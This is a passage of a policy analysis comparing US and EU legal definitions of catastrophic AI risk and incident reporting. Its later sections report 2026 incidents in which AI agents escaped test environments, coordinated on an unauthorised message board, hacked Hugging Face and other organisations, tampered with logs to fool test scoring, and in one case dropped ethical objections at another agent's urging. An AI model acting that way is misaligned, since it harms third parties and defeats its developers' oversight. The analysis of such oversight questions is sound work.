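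The bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" keeps the thresholds in California's SB 53 of more than 50 people or $1 billion, along with the single-incident requirement and the exclusions. The table shows where the two differ.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level" help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help "not publicly available" with those weapons or a "cyber weapon" |
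| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it results in death or injury | Always reportable |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |

The term "cyber weapon" partly fills a gap in California's list, which covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. The federal definition can apply when a criminal gang directs a model to write malicious software. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", and many attacks need no special software. If a model helped a gang guess a password and then use a power company's own administrative tools to shut down its network, a court would have to decide whether a cyber weapon was involved.

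Replacing "expert-level" with "not publicly available" broadens the definition in some cases and narrows it in others. If a model gives a stalled group one simple, unpublished tip that lets it finish a nerve agent, the model meets the federal wording even if the tip is not expert-level. However, a developer could argue that help is publicly available when a rival's chatbot gives it to anyone who asks. The bill's separate exclusion for public information rules out this argument by counting only sources other than foundation models, but the weapons clause has no such limit.

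That could bring back the moving baseline that weakens marginal-risk tests. Once one public model could help an amateur grow a pathogen, every later model that did the same might fall outside the weapons clause. On a literal reading, even a model's own release would make its help publicly available. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* refers to help "not otherwise publicly available", which suggests that the sponsors meant to exclude the model itself from the comparison. That phrase doesn't settle whether help from rival models counts as publicly available. Congress could settle it by repeating the exclusion's wording in the weapons clause.

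The federal bill's financial test covers a different set of companies from California's. A start-up that spends $3 billion on AI over three years and earns $100 million is a large developer under the federal bill but not under SB 53. The reverse is true of a company that earns $2 billion a year and spends $600 million on AI over three years. The federal test is probably better at covering companies that train powerful models before they have many customers.

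### When a risk is "imminent"

The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines this term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

In ordinary English, an imminent danger is about to cause harm. The bill's definition applies "present" to the risk instead of the harm, and a risk can be present long before any harm occurs. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of helping someone kill 500 people in the next five years. If 2% counts as "material", the model poses a catastrophic risk today. That risk is present and so, on a literal reading, imminent, although the attack may be four years away and will probably never happen.

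On that reading, "imminent" adds nothing, since every existing catastrophic risk is a present one. Courts try to avoid interpretations that make a word useless, so a judge might require some sign that the harm itself was close. The developer could also argue that the rest of the section treats imminence as a matter of degree, because the Secretary must give notice before acting unless the "imminence of the catastrophic risk" leaves no time. The government could answer that Congress wrote its own definition and a court should follow it.

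Both readings have drawbacks. If the Secretary has to show that harm is days away, the power may be useless against a model that can design a pathogen, because nobody will know when a user has started designing one. If any present risk is enough, the Secretary can suspend a model whenever its developer admits to a material risk of catastrophe in its own safety report. Developers would then have a reason to write less candid reports.

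A better definition might refer to how soon the government has to act to prevent the harm. For example, a company might plan to publish a model's weights tomorrow, with the likely attack a year away. The government would have to act before publication, since nobody can recall the weights. The bill's current wording could cover this case, but only by also covering nearly every other catastrophic risk.

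### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The bill gives the verification organizations another test to apply. They must judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both.

This addresses how much risk is tolerable, which California's definition does not specify. It is also close to an expected-value calculation, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and society values preventing a death at $10 million. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people means 10 expected deaths, or $100 million. The benefits are 500 times as large, so the model passes easily.

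If the possible disaster is a pandemic that kills 10 million people, a 1% probability makes the expected loss $1 trillion, and the model fails. At 0.01%, the expected loss is $10 billion and it passes. The cutoff is a probability of 0.05%, or one in 2,000. No existing test can distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from a risk of one in 4,000, so for the worst disasters, whether a model passed would depend almost entirely on which expert the verifier believed.

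A more basic weakness of the test is that it allows a model to be more dangerous simply because it is useful. In the first example, a safeguard that cost $1 million and halved the chance of disaster would save $50 million in expected losses, so any sensible regulator would want it. But the model already passes without it, and under the bill verifiers recommend the corrective actions "necessary to achieve acceptable levels", so a developer could refuse. A rule based on whether each further safeguard is worth its cost would work better than one that compares the model's whole benefit with its whole risk.

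It is also unclear whose benefits count. The gains go largely to the developer and its customers, while a pandemic would also kill people who had never used the model. The bill lets a verifier add up the benefits and harms without considering who gains and who loses. Because "catastrophic risk" requires more than 50 victims, the calculation excludes a disaster that would kill 40 people.

Passing this test wouldn't protect a model from an emergency order. The verifier has to alert the Secretary when a model fails the test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary's own power is defined without reference to benefits. The verifier could accept the model with $50 billion in benefits, and the Secretary could still suspend it. A court might find it arbitrary to ignore such large benefits, but the bill gives the company no clear argument for this.

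### From a disclosure term to a stop order

A developer unsure whether a danger counts as a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 can report it and explain its doubts. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official applies the same words, even if the company disagrees, and the company may lose its main product during the dispute.

The House of Representatives text sets out the procedure in detail:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
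2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and is renewable.
4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise.

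No court could review a provisional order until a final one existed, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore spend up to 45 days under suspension before any judge considered whether the feared disaster met the definition. If the Secretary then let the provisional order lapse, no judge would ever consider that question. Testing the definition by ignoring an order would be risky, because violations could cost $10 million a day and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

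These powers also make gaps in the definition more serious. If a developer leaves a series of separate frauds out of its published report because they aren't a "single incident", the public is slightly less informed. The same words would prevent the Secretary from using the emergency power to stop a model that is committing those frauds. Making every term broader wouldn't fix this, because the Secretary could then suspend models that pose little danger.

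The sponsors relied on procedure to limit the damage from vague wording. Orders expire, can apply to particular users or uses instead of the whole model, and must describe the conditions for lifting them. That is a sensible approach to an emergency power. But the requirement for a technical assessment is weaker than it looks, because the Secretary has to prepare one only if the department "has published methods bearing on the finding", and the section doesn't require it to publish any.

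The bill also makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule applies only when that risk is a substantial part of the reason for the limit, so it might not prevent another suspension like the one in June. An official who cited the danger of a foreign government obtaining the model could argue that export controls were still available. The definition would then affect how officials described their reasons, perhaps more than it affected what they did.

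### What the companies proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic both offered federal proposals. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint refers to "severe risk" but does not define it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The omission is odd because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives figures for "severe harm". If Congress adopted OpenAI's term without a definition, a court might have to choose between those figures and the much lower ones in SB 53.

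Anthropic's draft bill, which became public through press reports in October, is more specific about when the government could intervene. It limits the relevant dangers to three causes, requires the danger to be imminent and calls for a judge's order. Because the government would need that order first, the model would stay in use while lawyers argued about the meaning of "imminent", whereas under the FRONTIER Act it stays suspended during the argument.

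Whether it is worse to suspend a model wrongly or too late depends on the model. Wrongly suspending an accounting assistant would inconvenience its customers for a few weeks and might cost its developer a great deal of money. A model that is helping someone build a weapon could do irreversible harm in the same few weeks. Anthropic's approach need not be slow, because judges can issue urgent orders within hours, but a judge would have to understand the technical evidence just as quickly.

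### The Senate talks and the coalition letter

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a different standard. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that they discussed letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and letting the Secretary send government auditors to test their products. Reuters couldn't determine what would count as "reasonable".

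A duty of reasonable care shifts the vagueness from the definition of harm to the precautions required. Courts have long applied this duty to cars and medicines, where they can compare a defendant with other careful companies. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and if all of them test their models inadequately, industry practice is a poor guide. The negotiators also discussed giving federal courts a role in decisions to block a model's release, and barring states from enforcing their own laws about certain risks.

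*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week, but they did not. On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill, with no committee action before the November election. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill yet. President Trump had meanwhile suggested that existing law was sufficient, so he might have vetoed a bill even if senators had agreed on one.

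While the talks continued, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory standards set by the government, independent audits, and a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published on September 16 (ARI, 2026), refers to "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", which is far from a statutory threshold of 51 casualties. The coalition cared more about who would set the standards than about the definition. Its members did not want Congress to enact a term and then let each company decide what it required.

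This criticism is fair for SB 53 and partly fair for the FRONTIER Act. Under the House bill, developers still choose their own risk thresholds, but the government sets minimum requirements for their frameworks and outside verifiers judge the results.

### Risk wording and the reach of preemption

The FRONTIER Act also uses "catastrophic risk" to determine which state laws it displaces. The July text bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reporting, transparency about catastrophic risk, or outside audits of that risk. The sponsors' summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. A broader definition would therefore increase the Secretary's power and reduce that of the states.

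A state could still require reports about a risk that would kill 40 people, since that isn't catastrophic under the federal definition. The part of the bill on incident reporting is less clear because it uses "catastrophic harm", which the bill never defines. The word "new" is also unclear, since California could argue that SB 53's obligations were already in force, although the sponsors plainly meant to displace them.

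According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors had already narrowed the preemption clause over seven weeks so that it covered only the catastrophic-risk issues the bill addressed, and not state laws on subjects such as child safety and privacy. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the result. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan went further on November 19 and released a summary of a version with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would remain in force.

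A federal floor requires someone to decide which of two laws is more protective. Suppose a state's definition of catastrophic risk, a threat to more than 20 people, is stricter than the federal one, but its 30-day deadline for reporting incidents is looser. Courts could compare the laws clause by clause and apply the stricter version of each, but the developer would then have to follow a combination that no legislature had passed.

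### Other bills, and what Congress had done by December

Several other proposals do not use California's definition. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to remain able to shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers a system if its training compute cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Cost and revenue are easy to check, but a newly released system has no revenue from the previous year, so the bill would seem to exclude it during its first months, when people understand it least.

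Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans to ban "artificial superintelligence." WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes their summary, which covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" as well as those able to dominate humans. The quoted phrase could be much broader than the name suggests, because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. It might cover a model that only matches an average person at most mental tasks, which most people wouldn't call superintelligence.

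A 2026 proposal in the Congressional Record follows the unquantified style of 2023 and sets no number of victims. It defines a "covered artificial intelligence security risk" as the "potential" for AI to do things such as substantially facilitate a weapon or disrupt critical infrastructure in a way likely to have a "significant impact" on security, the economy or public health. "Potential" is a lower bar than "material", since almost any capable model has some potential to help with a weapon.

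Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More ambitious drafts followed. On November 19, Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced a proposal that became a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

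Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of these bills. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators would work inside AI companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The severity wording matters less in such a law because developers have to meet a published standard instead of deciding for themselves what "catastrophic" means. But most of the duties would start only after 18 months. Until then, the main safeguard would be the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders, which would still depend on a general description of danger.

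Congress had not enacted any of these definitions by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee, and Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts an uphill battle for Democrats in the new Congress, partly because Trump opposes anything that might hinder the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain. The accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September is voluntary, but the White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

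### Who would settle the vague terms

For 40 years, when a federal statute was ambiguous, courts generally accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

The decision still allows Congress to give an agency discretion. A statute can expressly authorize an agency to define a particular term or fill in the details of a scheme. It can also use a flexible word such as "reasonable", which indicates that Congress wanted the agency to exercise judgment. The Senate negotiators' proposed duty to take reasonable steps might therefore have left the Secretary of Commerce considerable discretion, within limits that a court would set.

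Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for verifiers, and criteria for when a change to a model is "substantial". The bill does not expressly authorize anyone to define "material", "imminent" or "cyber weapon". If the Secretary suspended a model over a 2% risk, a court would probably defer to the department's estimate of the risk because it is a technical finding. Whether the statute allows a suspension at 2% is closer to a question of law, and the court could disagree with the department about it.

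The Under Secretary might use the rules on frameworks to set a minimum probability for the disasters that developers must assess, as New York's new office could. But that minimum wouldn't bind a court deciding whether the same risk justified an emergency order. If Congress wants an agency to set a numerical threshold for "material" that applies for all purposes, it needs to say so in the statute.

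The bill is more explicit about its coverage thresholds. The Under Secretary can raise the figure of 10^26 operations and the revenue and spending figures, but can't lower them. Yet the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the operations figure because they let smaller training runs produce equally capable models. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations turned out in 2029 to be good at designing pathogens, only Congress could bring it into the category.

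The thresholds are supposed to cover the models that present "catastrophic risk", but the bill defines that term as a risk from a frontier model, which means a model above the compute threshold. A smaller model therefore cannot present a catastrophic risk under the bill's definition. The Under Secretary could follow the instruction without ever finding a dangerous model that the threshold had missed.

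There is a reasonable case for letting an official raise the threshold but not lower it. Small companies know that the official can't suddenly extend the law to them, and developers above the old threshold can be exempted when large training runs become routine. But this power can only correct a threshold that covers too many models, not one that covers too few. Letting the official lower the threshold after public notice, for models that had failed a stated safety test, would protect small companies nearly as well.

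### A capability definition that an agency keeps current

In 2024, the Center for Data Innovation asked the Commerce Department for performance thresholds. It has since argued for a capability-based federal definition that CAISI would keep up to date. It objects that a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will cover more and more models. If the chip cost of a training run that size fell by 30% a year from about $70 million in 2024, it would be about $24 million in 2027, which many companies whose models were far from the best could afford.

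The FRONTIER Act's money tests partly resolve this objection, since a company that trains one such model on a modest budget would avoid the audits and verifiers, though it would still have to publish reports and disclose incidents. More importantly, neither the money tests nor the power to raise the compute threshold addresses the risk from a small but dangerous model.

A capability definition could help if CAISI chose the right tests. It could test for skill in virology as well as hacking, and could replace a benchmark once most models could pass it. Executive Order 14409 shows that the government is willing to define a category this way, although its secret threshold would be a poor example for a law with penalties. If Congress expressly instructed CAISI to define the covered capabilities, its choices would also be easier to defend in court after *Loper Bright*.

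As with other capability tests, nobody would know before training a model whether the law covered it, and CAISI can't test every model. An agency that can redefine the category every year can keep it current, but could just as easily shrink it under political pressure.

These problems are a reason to adopt the arrangement that Heim and Koessler favour, in which compute triggers testing and the results determine which models are subject to the heavier duties, with a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data. Congress would set out the dangers and the purpose, and CAISI would publish the tests and passing levels after public comment. Developers would know before training whether they had to be tested, though no one would know the result in advance.

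## How the AI incidents of 2026 fall under each definition

While Congress was debating these definitions, AI models broke into the computers of several organisations during tests. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The break-ins are a useful test of the legal wording because they were serious but far from catastrophic.

### What happened

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards and was running them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but they got out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained "limited private data" and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says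 its own customers' data was unaffected.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own tests. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21 and later added that the models had also used accounts on four other online services. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outside investigation based on six days at OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents, or copies of models working on separate tasks, had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI responded properly, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

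Less is known about the Australian case. In June, OpenAI models accessed non-public files on a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The incident was publicly known by November 16, when California sued OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state's complaint refers to non-public data from Australian government websites. The article reports no further harm from the access.

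Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes the models as having broken out of their test environments. That wording suggests more initiative by the models than "misconfigured" does, and the difference affects some of the verdicts below.

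The table applies five definitions to these events. Two of its rows are hypothetical because President Trump revoked the 2023 order and the FRONTIER Act is only a bill.

| Definition | Hugging Face | Australian portal | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious risk" (2023 order) | Very probably met by the models | Uncertain | Probably met by the models |
| "Catastrophic risk" (SB 53) | Harm far too small, but uncertain as evidence of a larger risk | Harm far too small, and weak evidence of a larger risk | Harm far too small, but uncertain as evidence of a larger risk |
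| "Critical safety incident" (SB 53) | Probably not, but uncertain | No, on the known facts | Probably not, but uncertain |
| "Critical safety incident" (FRONTIER Act) | Yes, as a loss of control | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| "Serious incident" (EU AI Act) | Uncertain | Probably not | Uncertain |

### "Serious risk" as a judgment about the model

The 2023 order used "serious risk" to classify models by the tasks they perform well, so an incident matters only as evidence of what a model can do. The models that attacked Hugging Face found and exploited previously unknown flaws in several organisations' software without human direction, which is very close to the order's example of a dangerous cyber task. A lawyer could dispute whether the targets were the "wide range" in that example, but the models also got into an application on another cloud platform. The models' reduced safeguards would not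 have helped OpenAI's case, because the order disregarded safeguards.

The Australian access is weaker evidence of capability, because opening the files took little skill if the website had protected them badly. Anthropic's models may also have needed little skill, although breaching three separate organisations suggests more than luck.

The order did not separately require incident reports, but OpenAI's hacking test would arguably have counted among the red-team results that companies above the compute threshold had to report. Commerce might therefore have learned about the Hugging Face attack from a routine report on test results, perhaps months later.

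### California's four kinds of incident

None of the three incidents is known to have injured anyone, so two of SB 53's four categories, stolen model weights and loss of control, don't apply.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) also rule out the category for harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which they read as requiring mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The looser reading also counts a catastrophic risk that materialized on a small scale, but the risk must still have been material beforehand.

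The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena found each element of this category uncertain in the Hugging Face case, and thought the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to satisfy. They concluded that OpenAI was "arguably" not required to report.

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the deception category and covers only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion by reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes evaluations like OpenAI's. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably falls outside the exclusion because OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking against an assigned target in a closed environment.

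The evidence of deception has also become stronger since they wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In an August summary of the outside investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents tried to trick the software that scored the test, including by tampering with logs. Scoring software is not obviously one of the developer's "controls", but logs are a common means of monitoring. The argument for a report was therefore stronger in September than in July, but a company or regulator would still have had to show materially increased catastrophic risk.

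If the attack was reportable, SB 53 gave OpenAI 15 days from discovery to report it. OpenAI says its monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and that it connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day, so a report would have been due in early August. California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But one OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a company has "discovered" an incident when one team has seen part of it. If the escape in May was reportable and the team's knowledge counted, the deadline for reporting it passed about a month before the attack.

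New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws would raise the same doubts.

### Whether a harmless loss of control is reportable

SB 53 deliberately excludes a loss of control that injures nobody, unless it qualifies under the deception category. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, saying that some categories were narrowed to incidents that "actually result in harm".

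The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House of Representatives, has no such exclusion. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly count as a loss of control under the bill, because hundreds of agents acted outside their test environment for days without OpenAI's knowledge or permission.

The other two cases are harder to classify because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". Suppose a developer mistakenly gives a model internet access, and the model attacks a real company while carrying out its assigned task. If the developer could have stopped the model at any moment but wasn't watching, it is unclear whether the developer lost control or merely failed to use it. Anthropic's misconfigured tests may raise this question. In the Australian case, a model with permission to browse the web might have exceeded its instructions without escaping from anything.

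The broader wording would also produce many more reports. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A federal office could easily read 80 short reports from one company and might notice a pattern that no single report revealed. The greater danger is that companies would define "loss of control" narrowly if they had to report every instance.

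### Whether a minor event can be evidence of a catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 concerns what might happen, so the limited harm at Hugging Face doesn't settle whether such a risk exists. A minor event can still matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a disaster requires agents to escape from a test, reach a critical system such as a power grid, and then do more than $1 billion of damage. A developer estimates a 1% chance of an escape this year, a 1% chance that escaped agents reach a critical system, and a 10% chance that they then do that much damage. The overall risk is one in 100,000.

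Then some agents escape and do little harm. If the developer now puts the chance of another escape at 50% and keeps its other estimates the same, its estimate of the overall risk rises 50-fold, to one in 2,000. The escape is therefore evidence of increased catastrophic risk despite doing little harm, although a court might still find one in 2,000 too small to be "material".

The risk is harder to dismiss when escapes are frequent. On the same figures, each escape has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster, so 80 escapes would have a combined chance of nearly 8%. OpenAI's 80 or so reported cases all ended without a disaster, but this is only weak evidence that the chance per escape is low. Even if the cases were independent and equally dangerous, they would rule out only disaster rates above about 4% per escape, at the 95% confidence level.

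The Hugging Face attack showed that agents could carry out a cyberattack without supervision and evade their developer's control, both of which are on California's list of dangerous conduct. However, OpenAI found that the agents were fixated on passing their test, and that some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. This suggests that they were unlikely to seek out a power grid to attack. But the refusals were not reliable, since one agent dropped its objections after another agent on the message board told it to go ahead.

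The attack also made later ones easier to foresee. The California Attorney General argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that even this attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and accepts that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. After such a statement, a company could hardly claim that a similar escape was unforeseeable.

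Even if no incident report was due, SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover the risk of models getting around oversight during internal use. A competent assessment of that risk written after July would have to account for the Hugging Face attack, but the public would not see the summary sent to the state.

### Why the EU's verdicts are uncertain

An EU "serious incident" must involve a listed kind of harm. In the Hugging Face incident, the most plausible kind is a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which could include those in data-protection law. OpenAI described the stolen data as limited, which leaves open whether it included personal information about people in the EU. Serious harm to property is also possible, but OpenAI's account doesn't include a figure for Hugging Face's losses.

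The reporting duty in Article 55 may also not cover every model involved. It applies to providers of models on the EU market, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal research model. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part and copied private data into a public dataset, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the whole event fell outside the Act.

The Code of Practice probably gives a clearer answer than the Act because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately. OpenAI's agents had also gained full administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, so this category could apply even if it covers only breaches of the developer's own systems.

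The Australian access incident probably falls outside the EU definition, because the clause on fundamental rights refers to EU law and nobody has reported harm to patients' health. Whether Anthropic's breaches qualify depends on who the three organisations were and what the models took or damaged.

### What the companies reported and what officials said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Mission Local adds that the law did not cover Anthropic's breaches either.

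None of the news reports cited here mentions an SB 53 incident report from either company. Either company could have filed one confidentially, since Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers a confidential channel and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

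KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the attack. OpenAI says it also notified affected organisations, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for "serious incidents", meaning conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack clearly fits this definition, and the Australian access fits if the models bypassed a control to reach the files. But the proposal as quoted would require only monitoring, so a company could comply without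 reporting the incidents it detects.

Senator Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law. In September he told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because the bill would have required reports of incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

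### Missed warnings or ordinary crimes

Critics think the definitions missed the kind of warning that a reporting law should catch. Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only mass deaths or enormous losses, officials will learn little that they don't already know. They also object that SB 53 makes the first report depend on whether a model deceived anyone and whether the risk to the public rose, which a developer or official may need a full investigation to learn. *Trust but Verify*, a November study by Ziosi and others (2026) of how to implement SB 53, similarly concludes that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

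The argument for the definitions is that they reserve exceptional government powers for extreme harm. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Business Today notes that none of the year's incidents caused harm on that scale. Under a lower threshold, officials might have suspended models used by millions of people because of an attack that Hugging Face had already contained.

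Officials did respond under ordinary law. California's attorney general opened an investigation and said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that 15 states sought information from OpenAI and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies. California then sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance; IBTimes UK lists no separate claim under SB 53.

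OpenAI said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

But ordinary law fits these events imperfectly. A researcher at the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state behind the same intrusion would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. A violation generally requires a person to access a computer intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended this attack. California's data-breach law requires the hacked company to disclose the breach, not the company whose model did the hacking. The unfair-competition penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The state is also asking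 for a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which would matter much more.

The argument about extraordinary powers is a good reason to set a high threshold for suspending a model, but not for requiring SB 53's incident report, which needs only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The FRONTIER Act sets a different threshold for each, requiring reports of any loss of control but allowing emergency suspension only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

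Ordinary enforcement also depends on someone learning what happened. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, and OpenAI chose to publish its findings. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general says the true extent of OpenAI's violations is still unknown because the company has not been transparent.
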